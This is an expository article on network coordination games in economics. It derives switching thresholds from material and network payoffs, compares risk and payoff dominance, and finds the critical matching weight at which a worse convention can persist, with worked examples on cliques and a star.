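# Network coordination payoffs: when matching one's neighbours produces a single convention

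## Matching one's neighbours as a game

A network coordination game is a mathematical model in which agents, such as people or firms, are each linked to some of the others and do better when they make the same choice as these neighbours. Economists and philosophers use such models to explain how people settle on shared languages, currencies, file formats and manners without anyone ordering them to, and why a shared habit sometimes stops at a border. Each agent responds only to its neighbours, and theorists try to work out the resulting pattern across the whole population, which may be one common choice, several regional ones, or whatever mixture the agents started with.

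Choosing a messaging program is a simple case. Suppose there are two programs, A and B, and messages do not pass between them. A has clearer calls and drains the battery less, so a person with no contacts would pick A. A person with contacts also wants the program they have, and may put up with B to get it. What the rest of the country has installed makes no difference to her. Zhang and Bolton (2012), in *Social Network Coordination*, argue that this is true of products in general, since a customer has to coordinate with the people she will use the product with, not with everybody else. Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, gives the example of text editors, where co-workers' choices probably matter more than market share.

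### The network and the payoff

A network is a set of agents and the links between them. An agent's neighbours are the agents it is directly linked to, and its degree, d, is the number of neighbours it has. A network is connected if any two agents are joined by a chain of links. For example, five people in a row, each linked to the people next to them, form a connected network. The two at the ends have degree 1, and the three in the middle have degree 2. The people at the ends can influence each other only through those between them. Removing the link between the second and third person splits the row into two separate networks.

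Links here run both ways, so if one player cares about another's action, the other cares in return. Morris (2000) calls this a substantive assumption in *Contagion*. It fails, for example, when a junior employee has to open every file her manager sends but the manager never opens hers. Morris also assumes that the network is connected, but only for convenience, since his results apply separately to each connected piece of a network.

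The payoff has two parts. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2023), in *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments*, call them the material payoff, which an action earns whatever the neighbours do, and the network payoff, which is a weight τ times the number of neighbours taking the same action. Let A be the action with the higher material payoff, let Δ be the amount by which it is higher, and let m be the number of an agent's d neighbours who play A. Then:

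- playing A pays (material payoff of A) + τ × m
- playing B pays (material payoff of B) + τ × (d − m)

The weight τ is the amount of material payoff an agent would give up to match one more neighbour.

Suppose a person has four contacts. Program A is worth 2 to her in itself, program B is worth 1, and each contact who uses the same program as she does adds 1. Then d = 4, Δ = 1 and τ = 1.

| Contacts on A | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Better choice |
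|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 4 = 5 | B |
| 1 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 | B |
| 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 + 2 = 3 | A |
| 3 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 | A |
| 4 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 1 + 0 = 1 | A |

If only one of her contacts uses A, she uses B, even though she thinks A is the better program. If her contacts split evenly, the two network payoffs cancel and she chooses A for its quality. The formula is crude in some respects. It gives a fortieth contact the same weight as the first and a spouse the same weight as a plumber, and it leaves out people who are not her contacts.

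The right-hand column lists her best responses. A best response is the action that gives an agent the highest payoff given what the neighbours are doing, and a Nash equilibrium is a pattern of actions in which everyone is playing a best response. If everybody in the network has four contacts and the payoffs above, everyone playing A is an equilibrium, because each person gets 6 and would get 1 by switching alone. Everyone playing B is also an equilibrium, because each person gets 5 and would get 2 by switching alone. People in the B equilibrium would all be better off if everyone switched to A, but no one gains by switching first.

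In most of the models, agents respond to what their neighbours are doing now, without forecasting what they will do next. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, defends this as a baseline for large populations, where one person can seldom change what happens and so has little reason to plan for it. He allows that it is less plausible in a village or a small profession, where an elder or a prominent member may be able to change the whole group's behaviour by setting an example.

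The model also assumes that an agent takes the same action towards all neighbours, and the network matters because of this assumption. Morris remarks that the strategic problem only becomes interesting once players cannot tailor their behaviour to each neighbour. If they could, and if all payoffs came from dealings with particular neighbours, each pair could settle on A or B independently of every other pair, and the shape of the network would have no effect. When one choice has to serve for all, a person with two contacts on A and two on B will fail to match two of them, and her choice affects the choices of all four. The assumption suits railways, since a railway has one gauge, but many people have two messaging programs on the same telephone, and to that extent the model overstates their difficulty.

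### Conventions, global and local

The usual starting point for the study of shared habits of this kind is the philosopher David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's account as still arguably the received view in philosophy. Lewis began with coordination problems, in which people could act together to their mutual benefit in several ways but need to choose the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two friends who want to dine together and do not mind which of two restaurants they go to.

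For Lewis, a convention is a regularity in how members of a population behave in a recurring situation, and it must satisfy five conditions. Everyone conforms to it. Everyone expects everyone else to conform. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. Everyone prefers that all conform, provided that at least all but one do. There is also an incompatible regularity that everyone would likewise prefer all to follow if at least all but one followed it. This fifth condition makes a convention arbitrary, because people could have followed a different regularity that served them in the same way. All five conditions must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows they hold, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on.

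Economists have mostly used a simpler definition of convention. *The Economics of Convention* (Young, 1996) describes a convention as a pattern of behaviour that is "customary, expected and self-enforcing", and formally as an equilibrium that everyone expects in an interaction with more than one equilibrium. On a network, a convention is then an equilibrium in which the whole population takes one action, though another common action would also be stable. In the example with four contacts, all-A and all-B are both conventions.

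This differs from Lewis's notion in two ways. Agents who see only their neighbours need not know what the population as a whole is doing, let alone have common knowledge of it. (Some philosophers, including Ken Binmore, reject Lewis's common-knowledge condition in any case.) Lewis's fourth condition also has conformists wanting the last deviant to conform. In the network payoff, agents gain τ when a neighbour starts to match them and nothing when a stranger does, so agents whose neighbours already match them have no stake in whether the convention holds elsewhere in the network.

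Network conventions are also not always arbitrary in the way that driving on the right is. If Δ is large, a population on B has a worse convention than it might have had. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry cites Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman, who treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree that depends on how likely a solution is to emerge and to last. That fits the network model better than a yes-or-no test does, because the dynamic versions of the model are meant to calculate such likelihoods.

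A local convention is an action that one part of a network shares while another part keeps to a different one. Local conventions are common. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (Ye and Zino, 2024) maps the hand on which Europeans wear a wedding ring. Nearly everyone within a given country uses the same hand, but countries differ. The two exceptions it gives, the Netherlands and Spain, are themselves divided into uniform parts. Dutch Protestants wear the ring on the right and Dutch Catholics on the left, while Spaniards wear it on the right except in Catalonia and neighbouring regions. Young's 1996 article describes a more disruptive case, in which the different rail gauges of New South Wales and Victoria for a long time forced a mechanical switch on every train between Sydney and Melbourne.

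In his 2015 review, Young calls the general pattern "local conformity/global diversity" and attributes it to separation. Communities that seldom or never interact follow their own histories, in which chance plays a large part, and so end up with different norms. This explanation is reasonable, but it does not cover the Dutch Protestants and Catholics, who live in one country and have interacted a good deal.

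### The safe action and the rewarding one

There are two ways to judge which of two possible conventions is better, and they can lead to different conclusions. Suppose two neighbours play the following game, where each number is what the agent in the row earns.

| | Neighbour plays A | Neighbour plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 3 | 2 |
| Agent plays B | 0 | 4 |

Both (A, A) and (B, B) are equilibria. Each player gets 4 at (B, B) and only 3 at (A, A), so B is payoff-dominant. A is risk-dominant because it is the better reply to a neighbour who is equally likely to play either action. Against such a neighbour, A yields (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5 on average and B yields (0 + 4)/2 = 2. Equivalently, a player loses more by playing B against a neighbour on A (getting 0 instead of 3) than by playing A against a neighbour on B (getting 2 instead of 4).

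John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who introduced both terms, held in 1988 that rational players would choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Harsanyi later changed his mind and adopted risk dominance as the criterion. The disagreement is over what a player can assume about the other. B is the sensible choice if each player can count on the other to see that it is best for both, but A is the sensible choice if a player has to guess what the other will do. Agents in the network models respond to what they see rather than reasoning their way to an agreement, so risk dominance matters more in these models than one might expect.

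In the payoff formula with material and network parts, payoff dominance and risk dominance never conflict. The materially better action gives a payoff higher by Δ, both when comparing everyone taking it with everyone taking the other action and when the neighbours split evenly. The game in the table does not fit this formula, which gives matches on A and B the same weight. In the table, a match adds 1 to the payoff from A (3 instead of 2) and 4 to the payoff from B (4 instead of 0).

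The two kinds of game are nonetheless closely related. An agent's choice depends only on the difference in payoff between the two actions, and in the table A yields 3 more than B against a neighbour on A and 2 less against a neighbour on B. A material advantage of 1/2 for A together with a weight of 5/2 gives the same differences (1/2 + 5/2 = 3, and 1/2 − 5/2 = −2). An agent who plays the table with each of four neighbours and adds up the payoffs will therefore behave just like one who has Δ = 2 and τ = 5/2 in the formula. Findings about which action agents take carry over from one kind of game to the other, but findings about whether they are better off do not, since in the table everyone would do best if all chose B.

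### Where the model comes from

Lewis took the idea of a coordination problem from Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and gave it a precise form. Game theorists could then show that a population might settle on all-A or all-B, but they could not predict which. Weidenholzer explains that conventions are typically strict equilibria, in which anyone who deviates does worse, and that the refinements theorists use to discard implausible equilibria cannot discard strict ones.

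In the early 1990s several economists dropped the fully rational player, let agents follow simple rules and occasionally make mistakes, and studied where the population ended up. In the best known of these models, by Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, every player is equally likely to meet every other. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, studied players on a circle who interact only with those close by. Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, put the players on a grid. In his simplest case each player plays a two-person game with each of four neighbours and adds up the payoffs. At random moments a player gets the chance to revise, and picks the best response to the neighbours' current actions. Morris then sought to extend the theory beyond circles and grids, arguing that results that depend on one particular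 geometry are hard to interpret.

The material-plus-network form of Acemoglu and colleagues belongs to this family, with some changes. Their agents earn the material payoff once, however many neighbours they have, whereas an agent in the grid model earns a payoff from every link. Matching therefore matters more, relative to quality, to a well-connected agent than to an isolated one. They also count only strong links, such as those between relatives or co-workers, in the network payoff. Finally, they let the materially better action change over time because they wanted to understand how a society adapts.

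When everyone interacts with everyone, a large population has only uniform equilibria. Blume explains that all the players face practically the same mixture of actions, and so have the same best response. In a network, agents face different mixtures, so a connected network and a wish to match one's neighbours may not be enough to produce one common action. If the network is connected, a chain of links joins any agent on A to any agent on B, and somewhere along it two neighbours fail to match. Both lose by this, and if one of them switches, the mismatch moves along the chain, perhaps until everyone plays the same action.

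## From payoffs to a threshold for switching

The woman with four contacts in the messaging example moves to program A once two of them use it. The switching point for any other number of contacts, and for any Δ and τ, follows from the two payoffs in a few lines. An agent with d neighbours, m of them on A, does at least as well with A as with B when

- (material payoff of A) + τm ≥ (material payoff of B) + τ(d − m)

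Subtracting the material payoff of B from both sides leaves Δ, and the rest is rearrangement:

- Δ + τm ≥ τ(d − m)
- 2τm ≥ τd − Δ
- m ≥ d/2 − Δ/(2τ)
- m/d ≥ 1/2 − Δ/(2τd)

The right-hand side of the last line is the agent's threshold, the share of neighbours playing A above which she prefers A. The 2 appears because a neighbour who moves from B to A raises the payoff from A by τ and lowers the payoff from B by τ. A material advantage of Δ therefore makes up for Δ/(2τ) missing neighbours. If Δ is zero, the agent goes with the majority. In the messaging example, Δ and τ are both 1, so she needs more than 4/2 − 1/2 = 1.5 contacts on A, which means at least two.

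A player exactly at the threshold is indifferent. Morris lets her take the action whose spread he is studying, while Ye and Zino suggest that she might keep her current action. The tie-breaking rule seldom matters, because for most values of Δ and τ no whole number of neighbours falls exactly on the threshold.

Sociologists used thresholds before economists derived them from payoffs. Mark Granovetter's 1978 model takes each person's threshold as given and defines it as a share of the whole population, not just of their neighbours. Ye and Zino point out that the models also differ in whether people can switch back. In the usual threshold model, a person who has adopted something never gives it up. This suits solar panels, but an agent who compares payoffs will go back to B if enough neighbours do, as can happen with the spelling of a word.

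### The effect of having more neighbours

The table below uses Δ = 1 and τ = 2/5, so that Δ/(2τ) = 1.25.

| Neighbours (d) | d/2 − 1.25 | Threshold as a share | Fewest neighbours on A for A to be better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.75 | −75% | 0 |
| 2 | −0.25 | −12.5% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 8.3% | 1 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 18.8% | 1 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 25% | 2 |
| 10 | 3.75 | 37.5% | 4 |
| 40 | 18.75 | 46.9% | 19 |
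| 100 | 48.75 | 48.8% | 49 |

The threshold rises with the number of neighbours and approaches one half without reaching it. A person with a hundred neighbours practically follows the majority, since a material gain of 1 is small compared with the 40 she could earn by matching all of them.

The threshold is negative at the top of the table. Two neighbours on B give a network payoff of 2 × 2/5 = 0.8, which is less than the material gain of 1, so an agent with two neighbours chooses A even if both are on B. Setting m = 0 in the second line of the derivation gives the general condition, Δ ≥ τd, or d ≤ Δ/τ. An agent with no more than Δ/τ neighbours chooses A whatever the others do (if d is exactly Δ/τ and every neighbour is on B, she is indifferent). *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) has the same rule for thresholds at or below zero.

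These agents can start A spreading. Langtry, Taylor and Zhang (2024) observe in *Network Threshold Games* that researchers modelling contagion usually have to assume some first adopters, but not if some agents prefer the new action whatever their neighbours do. In the payoff formula used here, the first adopters are the people with the fewest neighbours, who need not like A any more than others do.

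Como, Durand and Fagnani (2020), in *Optimal Targeting in Super-Modular Games*, exclude such agents from their model by capping the material gap at what an agent could earn by matching all her neighbours. This loses little generality, because one can include the fixed agents' effect in their neighbours' payoffs. For example, an agent with ten neighbours, two of whom always play A, gets 2τ = 0.8 from those two if she plays A and nothing from them if she plays B. She therefore behaves like someone with eight neighbours and a material gap of 1.8, who needs 8/2 − 1.8/0.8 = 1.75 neighbours on A, which rounds up to two. Adding the two fixed neighbours gives four, as in the table.

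### Counting neighbours or taking the share

So far the network payoff has been τ times the number of matching neighbours, which is the count form. In the share form it is τ times the fraction of neighbours who match. The comparison between A and B is then Δ + τ(m/d) ≥ τ(1 − m/d), which gives

- m/d ≥ 1/2 − Δ/(2τ)

In the share form, the threshold does not depend on an agent's degree, so it is the same for every agent. The weight τ is now the value of matching all of one's neighbours rather than none, whereas in the count form it is the value of matching one more neighbour.

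The next table compares the two forms, still with Δ = 1. The weight is 2/5 in the count form and 8/5 in the share form, so the two agree for an agent with four neighbours. The last two columns show how large the material gap must be for an agent to choose A when every neighbour chooses B.

| Neighbours | Needed on A, count form | Needed on A, share form | Gap that settles it, count form | Gap that settles it, share form |
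|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 19 | 8 | 16 | 1.6 |

Someone who wants to bring in A by subsidising it would therefore spend the money differently under the two forms. In the count form, a person with forty contacts needs ten times the subsidy of a person with four, if none of their contacts has switched. In the share form, both need the same subsidy. The difference disappears on a network in which everyone has the same degree, such as Ellison's circle or Blume's grid, because rescaling τ then turns either form into the other.

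Most economists who work on thresholds in networks follow Morris and assume that everyone needs the same share of neighbours. Langtry and colleagues describe a smaller branch of the literature, beginning with Gagnon and Goyal in 2017, in which everyone needs the same number of neighbours. The count form fits neither branch, since the number and the share needed both rise with degree. Langtry and colleagues cover all these cases by allowing each agent any threshold and dividing the strength of her links by the number of neighbours she needs, so that everybody needs a total of 1. With the values in the first table, each link of an agent with ten neighbours would count for 1/3.75, or about 0.27, and each link of an agent with four for 1/0.75, or about 1.33. An agent with a negative threshold gets an extra link to an imaginary neighbour who always plays A. After this rescaling, a link no longer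 has the same weight at both ends, as Morris's results require it to.

### Evidence from peer effects

Researchers who study peer effects, the influence of friends and classmates on a person's behaviour, also ask whether people respond to the total of what their friends do or to the average. Liu, Patacchini and Zenou (2013), in *Peer Effects*, compared two models in which people choose an amount of effort rather than one of two actions. In the local-aggregate model, a person gains more from an extra unit of effort the greater her friends' total effort. In the local-average model, she loses payoff in proportion to the square of the difference between her effort and her friends' mean effort.

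If effort can only be 0 or 1, both models become threshold rules, and Langtry and colleagues show that this holds for a wide class of such games. In the local-average case, write the loss as φ/2 times the squared difference and let s be the share of friends who choose 1. Choosing 1 then costs (φ/2)(1 − s)² and choosing 0 costs (φ/2)s², so the network term favours 1 over 0 by (φ/2)(2s − 1), which is the share form with τ = φ/2.

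The local-aggregate case differs from the count form of matching. Each friend who chooses 1 makes 1 more attractive, and friends who choose 0 don't make it less so. A person therefore chooses 1 once a fixed number of friends do, however many friends she has, and a person with many friends reaches that number more easily. In the count form, each friend on B makes B more attractive, so a person with many friends needs more of them on A before she switches. The local-aggregate model suits an activity that is more fun or more productive in company, such as a sport, while the count form suits a choice between two incompatible programs.

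Liu and colleagues tested their models on a large survey of American teenagers that records who is friends with whom. Delinquency mostly followed the total activity of friends. In schoolwork both the total and the average mattered, but the average mattered more. Leaving out either effect made the estimate of the other too large. In the version published as *Endogenous peer effects* (2014), they again found that students conform to their friends in schoolwork, and that both effects matter in sport. They conclude that if the average matters, a policy has to shift most of a group at once, for instance a whole school, whereas if the total matters, it can work through one teenager, whose friends will respond to her.

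People may respond to the average without wanting to conform. In *Toward a General Theory of Peer Effects*, Boucher, Rendall and colleagues (2024) explain that the same equation results if people do not mind being different but find effort more rewarding when their friends' average is high. They separated the two motives using students who have no friends in the data. These students show how a person's own characteristics affect effort when there is no one to conform to, and a taste for conformity should weaken that effect among students with friends. The method assumes that characteristics such as age and gender matter to both groups in the same way, which Boucher and colleagues admit can be a strong assumption. They found that conformity was the stronger motive for study effort, fighting, smoking and drinking, and that the reward from friends' effort was stronger for school grades, clubs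 and exercise.

They also found that the plain average was often the wrong summary of friends' behaviour. For grades, a student's best-performing friends counted for more than the others, while for fighting and drinking, the friends who did least of it counted for more. *Who Matters to Whom?* (2026) therefore treats the rule for combining peers' actions into one number as a separate part of the model, with the average as one option. Both the count form and the share form treat all neighbours alike, so these findings are evidence against both, at least for teenagers and these activities. The findings don't directly test the count form of matching, and choosing between two incompatible conventions may work differently from choosing how hard to study.

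### Playing a game with every neighbour

The best responses of Blume's players on the grid follow the share form rather than the count form, even though the players add up what they earn from each neighbour. The same is true of anyone who plays a symmetric two-action coordination game with all her neighbours.

Write the payoffs to the agent in the row as follows, with a prime on d′ to keep it apart from the degree d.

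| | Neighbour plays A | Neighbour plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | a | c |
| Agent plays B | d′ | b |

In a coordination game a > d′ and b > c, so that matching is the best reply to either action. With m neighbours on A and d − m on B, action A pays am + c(d − m) and action B pays d′m + b(d − m). The advantage of A is

- (a − d′)m − (b − c)(d − m)

Now suppose instead that an agent has a matching weight τ and also gets a bonus g for each neighbour she has if she plays A, whether or not they match. The advantage of A is gd + τm − τ(d − m), which one can regroup as

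- (τ + g)m − (τ − g)(d − m)

The two expressions agree for every m if τ + g = a − d′ and τ − g = b − c. Adding and subtracting these equations gives the weight and the bonus:

- τ = [(a − d′) + (b − c)]/2
- g = [(a − d′) − (b − c)]/2

The material gap, Δ = gd, grows with the number of neighbours, d. When we substitute it into the threshold formula, d cancels and leaves 1/2 − g/(2τ), or (b − c)/[(a − d′) + (b − c)]. This is the critical share in both Morris and Weidenholzer. Averaging the payoffs instead of summing them, as Ye and Zino do, gives the same threshold because it divides both sides by d. The thresholds depend on degree only when an agent receives some of the material payoff once, regardless of how many neighbours it has.

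Real choices often have both kinds of material payoff. In the messaging example, clearer calls are worth more to someone with more people to call, while a longer battery life is worth about the same to everyone. If the one-off advantage is Δ₀ and the advantage per neighbour is g, the threshold is 1/2 − g/(2τ) − Δ₀/(2τd). The last term shrinks as d grows, so battery life affects the threshold mainly for people with few contacts, while clearer calls lower it by the same amount for everyone.

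For the game in the previous section, where a = 3, b = 4, c = 2 and d′ = 0, the formulas give the same weight of 5/2 and advantage of 1/2 as before, and a threshold of 2/5. An agent with five neighbours, two playing A and three playing B, is exactly at this threshold. She is indifferent because A gives a payoff of 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12 and B gives 2 × 0 + 3 × 4 = 12.

Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, write the same rule compactly. They code A as +1 and B as −1, sum the neighbours' codes, add a bonus of g/τ for each neighbour, and let the agent play A if the total is positive. In this example the codes sum to 2 − 3 = −1 and the bonus is 5 × 1/5 = 1, so the total is zero.

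The same arithmetic applies to people who would rather differ from their neighbours. *Network games with heterogeneous players* (2026) gives each player her own four payoffs and uses the sign of (a − d′) + (b − c), which is twice the weight τ. A player for whom this sum is negative may be an "anti-coordinator", who takes an action when enough of her neighbours take the other one.

### Why payoff dominance drops out

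The bonus g is positive exactly when a + c > b + d′, that is, when A is risk-dominant. Payoff dominance depends on whether a or b is larger, but a and b enter the formulas for τ and g only through the differences a − d′ and b − c.

One can see what this leaves out by changing the game. Take 2 away from everything an agent earns against a neighbour on B.

| | Neighbour plays A | Neighbour plays B |
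|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 3 | 0 |
| Agent plays B | 0 | 2 |

Before the change, everyone did best if all played B, with 4 each against 3. Now everyone does best if all play A, with 3 each against 2. The threshold is still 2/5, and every agent makes the same choices in the same circumstances. The change removed a payoff of 2 that an agent got from a neighbour on B whatever she played, so it could not affect her decision. An observer who saw only who switched, and when, could not tell the two games apart.

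Twice the bonus equals (a − b) + (c − d′), where the first difference compares the two conventions and the second compares the two ways of failing to match. The two kinds of dominance can conflict only if these differences have opposite signs. In the original game they are −1 and +2. In a plain matching payoff with a material gain, both equal the bonus, so no conflict arises. Game theorists call games with this conflict stag hunts, after the story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. *Evolution of Coordination in Social Networks* (2010) treats them separately from pure coordination games, in which players get a payoff only if they match.

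Theorists often replace a general game with a pure coordination game that has the same best responses. Ye and Zino set the payoff from matching on the old action to 1 and on the new one to 1 + α, where α is the relative advantage of the new action. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (Ye, Zino and Cao, 2026) gives the example of an agent with two neighbours on the new action and three on the old, who adopts the new one if α is at least 1/2. If A is the new action, the original game gives α = 3/2 − 1 = 1/2, so the agent with five neighbours is again indifferent. The term "relative advantage" can mislead, since A has a relative advantage of 1/2 in a game where everyone would be better off on B.

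Payoff levels do matter to agents who imitate whoever is doing well instead of working out a best response, as in models Weidenholzer surveys. In the original game, a B player surrounded by B players earns 4 per neighbour and an A player surrounded by A players earns 3, so an imitator who could see both would copy the B player. A best responder would ignore that comparison and respond to what her own neighbours were playing.

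## How the weight on matching changes what is stable

In the messaging example, everyone could stay on B because each matching contact was worth 1. If each had been worth 0.2, four contacts on B would have been worth less than the material gain from A, and nobody would have stayed. Every network has a minimum weight at which B can survive, and the threshold rule is enough to find it. The derivation below uses the count form of the network payoff. It assumes that the material payoffs are fixed and known to everyone, and that A is better by Δ > 0.

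### When a group can keep to B

Take a group of agents who all play B, and suppose that everyone outside the group plays A. A member with x neighbours inside the group and y outside earns τx by playing B and Δ + τy by playing A, if we measure material payoffs relative to that of B. She is willing to stay on B if τx ≥ Δ + τy, or

- x − y ≥ Δ/τ

Her surplus is x − y. If every member has a surplus of at least Δ/τ, the group can keep to B. A member with a surplus of exactly Δ/τ is indifferent, so she can stay. The assumption that all outsiders play A is the worst case for the group, because any outsider who plays B gives the members next to her more reason to stay. The group is therefore self-sustaining, whatever the rest of the network does.

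All-A is the only equilibrium exactly when no group of this kind exists. It is always an equilibrium, because an agent whose neighbours all play A gets the better material payoff and matches all of them by playing A too. The rest of the proof has two parts.

- Suppose there is an equilibrium in which some agents play B. Take all of these agents as the group. Their neighbours outside the group all play A, and each member is playing a best response, so each has a surplus of at least Δ/τ. A self-sustaining group therefore exists.
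- Suppose instead that a self-sustaining group exists. Put its members on B and everyone else on A. Some outsiders may have so many neighbours in the group that they prefer B, so let them switch, one at a time. Each switch makes B more attractive to the others, so nobody on B ever wants to leave. The switching has to stop because the population is finite, and when it does everyone is playing a best response and the group is still on B. All-A is therefore not the only equilibrium.

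When the group is the whole population, it has no outsiders, so each agent's surplus is her degree. All-B is then an equilibrium exactly when τ ≥ Δ/d_min, where d_min is the smallest degree in the network.

The required surplus, Δ/τ, falls as τ rises, so a group that can keep to B at one weight can also do so at any higher weight. Each network therefore has a single critical weight, and all-A is the only equilibrium until τ reaches it. From that weight upward, there are other equilibria too. Since a surplus is a whole number, the set of equilibria can change only when τ passes Δ, Δ/2, Δ/3 and so on.

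In the share form, a member stays on B if τ(x − y)/d ≥ Δ. When everyone plays B, (x − y)/d is 1 for every agent, and no smaller group can exceed this, so the critical weight is Δ on every network. The shape of the network matters only for smaller groups, through the smallest share of neighbours that any member has inside the group, which Morris calls its cohesion. The game that Ye and colleagues study has no separate material payoff. An agent there benefits from the better action only when a neighbour takes it too, so both unanimous patterns are always equilibria. The critical weight varies between networks only if agents earn some material payoff once, rather than once per neighbour.

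### Finding the critical weight

Checking every group is impractical, since thirty agents can form more than a billion of them. Removing unsatisfied agents one at a time is much quicker. For a given τ, the procedure starts with everyone on B. At each step, it moves to A one agent whose surplus, now her neighbours still on B minus her neighbours on A, is below Δ/τ, and it stops when there is no such agent. Those still on B are the largest group that can keep to it, and if nobody is left, all-A is the only equilibrium.

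Suppose the procedure removed some members of a self-sustaining group. When the first of them was removed, all the other members were still on B, so her surplus was at least as high as membership requires, and the procedure would not have removed her. It therefore never removes a member of a self-sustaining group, and the order in which it removes the others does not affect the result.

Langtry and colleagues use a procedure of this kind for any set of thresholds. After rescaling the links, they repeatedly delete everyone who has too few remaining neighbours, and they call what is left a core. They prove that the core gives the equilibrium with the fewest adopters of a new action, and that a population reaches this equilibrium if everyone starts on the old action and then keeps playing best responses. So the procedure also predicts what happens if A becomes available to a population that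 is all on B.

A small change to the procedure gives the critical weight directly. Instead of fixing τ, we remove the agent with the smallest surplus at each step and record that surplus, until no agents remain. If K is the largest recorded surplus, the critical weight is Δ/K.

When the procedure wrote down K, everyone remaining had a surplus of at least K, so they formed a group that can keep to B whenever Δ/τ ≤ K. No group can do better, because when the first member of any group leaves, her surplus is at least the smallest surplus in that group, and the number written down for her is at most K.

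The first number written down is the smallest degree, d_min, and no surplus can exceed the largest degree, d_max, so the critical weight lies between Δ/d_max and Δ/d_min. In a connected network it equals Δ/d_max only if everyone has the same degree. This is because a group whose members all have a surplus of d_max must consist of agents who each have d_max neighbours, all inside the group, and in a connected network such a group must be the whole population.

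Graph theorists have studied the same groups for other reasons. In *Partitioning a graph into defensive k-alliances*, Yero, Bermudo and colleagues (2009) define a defensive k-alliance as a set in which every member has at least k more neighbours inside than outside. This is the criterion above with k equal to Δ/τ, rounded up to a whole number. They cite a lower limit on the size of such a set, which follows from the definition. A member with d neighbours needs at least (d + k)/2 of them inside, so the set, including her, has at least (d + k)/2 + 1 members.

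The removal procedure quickly finds the largest self-sustaining group, which shows whether B can survive anywhere in a large network. Finding the smallest such group, and so the fewest people who can sustain B, can be much harder. According to *Defensive alliances in graphs* (2013), this problem is NP-complete, so a fast method that worked on every network would also solve many other problems that computer scientists regard as hard.

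### Two cliques joined by one link

A clique is a group in which everyone is linked to everyone else. This example has two cliques of five agents each, joined by a single link between one member of each. These two members, the bridge agents, have five neighbours, and the other eight agents have four. Here and in the next two examples, Δ = 1.

The removal procedure first takes out an ordinary member, whose surplus is 4. The rest of her clique then leaves with surpluses of 2, 0, −2 and −3. The bridge agent in the other clique now has four neighbours on B and one on A, so she leaves with a surplus of 3, and the others in her clique follow with 2, 0, −2 and −4. The largest surplus is 4, so the critical weight is 1/4.

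| Weight τ | Surplus needed | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | More than 4 | All-A |
| From 1/4 to just below 1/3 | More than 3, at most 4 | All-A, all-B |
| 1/3 and above | At most 3 | All-A, all-B, and either clique on B with the other on A |

When τ is between 1/4 and 1/3, everyone can stay on B, but one clique cannot stay on B if the other is on A, because its bridge agent switches. For example, at τ = 0.3 she gets 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 from B and 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 from A. After she switches, each of the other four gets 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 from B and 1.3 from A, so they switch too. At τ = 2/5, the bridge agent gets 1.6 from B and 1.4 from A, so the clique stays on B.

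No weight on matching makes a divided clique stable. If three members play B, an ordinary member among them has two neighbours on B and two on A, and this surplus of 0 is never enough to keep it on B. Once τ reaches 1/2, four members could keep playing B while the fifth plays A, but at that weight the fifth would prefer to switch to B.

### A star

In a star, one agent in the centre is linked to all the others, the leaves, who are linked only to her. Suppose there are ten leaves and τ = 1/2. If everyone plays B, the centre earns 5 from matching, so she won't give this up for a material gain of 1 by switching to A. A leaf earns only 1/2 from matching her one neighbour, so she does better by switching to A, whatever the centre does. All ten leaves switch, and the centre then follows them.

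The procedure removes five leaves with a surplus of 1 each, then the centre with a surplus of 0, and then the remaining leaves with −1 each. The critical weight is therefore 1. It would still be 1 with a thousand leaves, because a leaf's surplus is at most 1 in any group, and the centre by herself has no neighbours inside the group. Yero and colleagues likewise note that a star has no defensive k-alliance for k greater than 1.

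This holds for every finite network without closed loops, such as an organisation chart in which people deal only with their boss and their subordinates. Any group in such a network has a member with at most one neighbour inside it, so nobody can keep to B while τ is below Δ. Giving a central person more links does not help B survive there. B is easier to sustain when each person's contacts are in contact with others who also play B and these links close into loops, as they do in a clique.

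When the weight on matching is above 1, the star has exactly two equilibria, all-A and all-B. Each leaf's only neighbour is the centre. A leaf prefers A at any weight if the centre plays A, and at weights above 1 it also prefers B if the centre plays B, so every leaf then matches the centre.

### A clique with one extra agent

Suppose a sixth agent is attached to one member, the host, of a clique of five. The sixth agent has degree 1, the host has degree 5, and the other four have degree 4. At τ = 2/5, a member needs a surplus of 2.5 to stay on B, which in practice means 3. If everyone starts on B, the sixth agent switches to A at once, because she gives up a match worth 0.4 for a gain of 1. The host then has four neighbours on B and one on A, a surplus of 3, so she stays on B, as do the other four, who each have a surplus of 4. The population ends up divided even though everyone has the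 same preferences and started on the same action.

The procedure removes the extra agent with a surplus of 1, then the host with 3, then the other four with 2, 0, −2 and −4, so the critical weight is 1/3. A clique of five alone has a critical weight of 1/4, so the extra agent makes B harder to sustain for all five members, though only the host is linked to her. When τ lies between 1/4 and 1/3, the extra agent abandons B, then the host does, and then the rest of the clique.

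At τ = 0.34, only the extra agent switches, while at τ = 0.33 all six do. Langtry and colleagues find a similar jump in an example with links of different strength. Halving the strength of one link changes nobody's action, but cutting it by a further 2% makes three agents drop the action. They explain that an agent with only two actions either passes a change on in full or doesn't pass it on at all.

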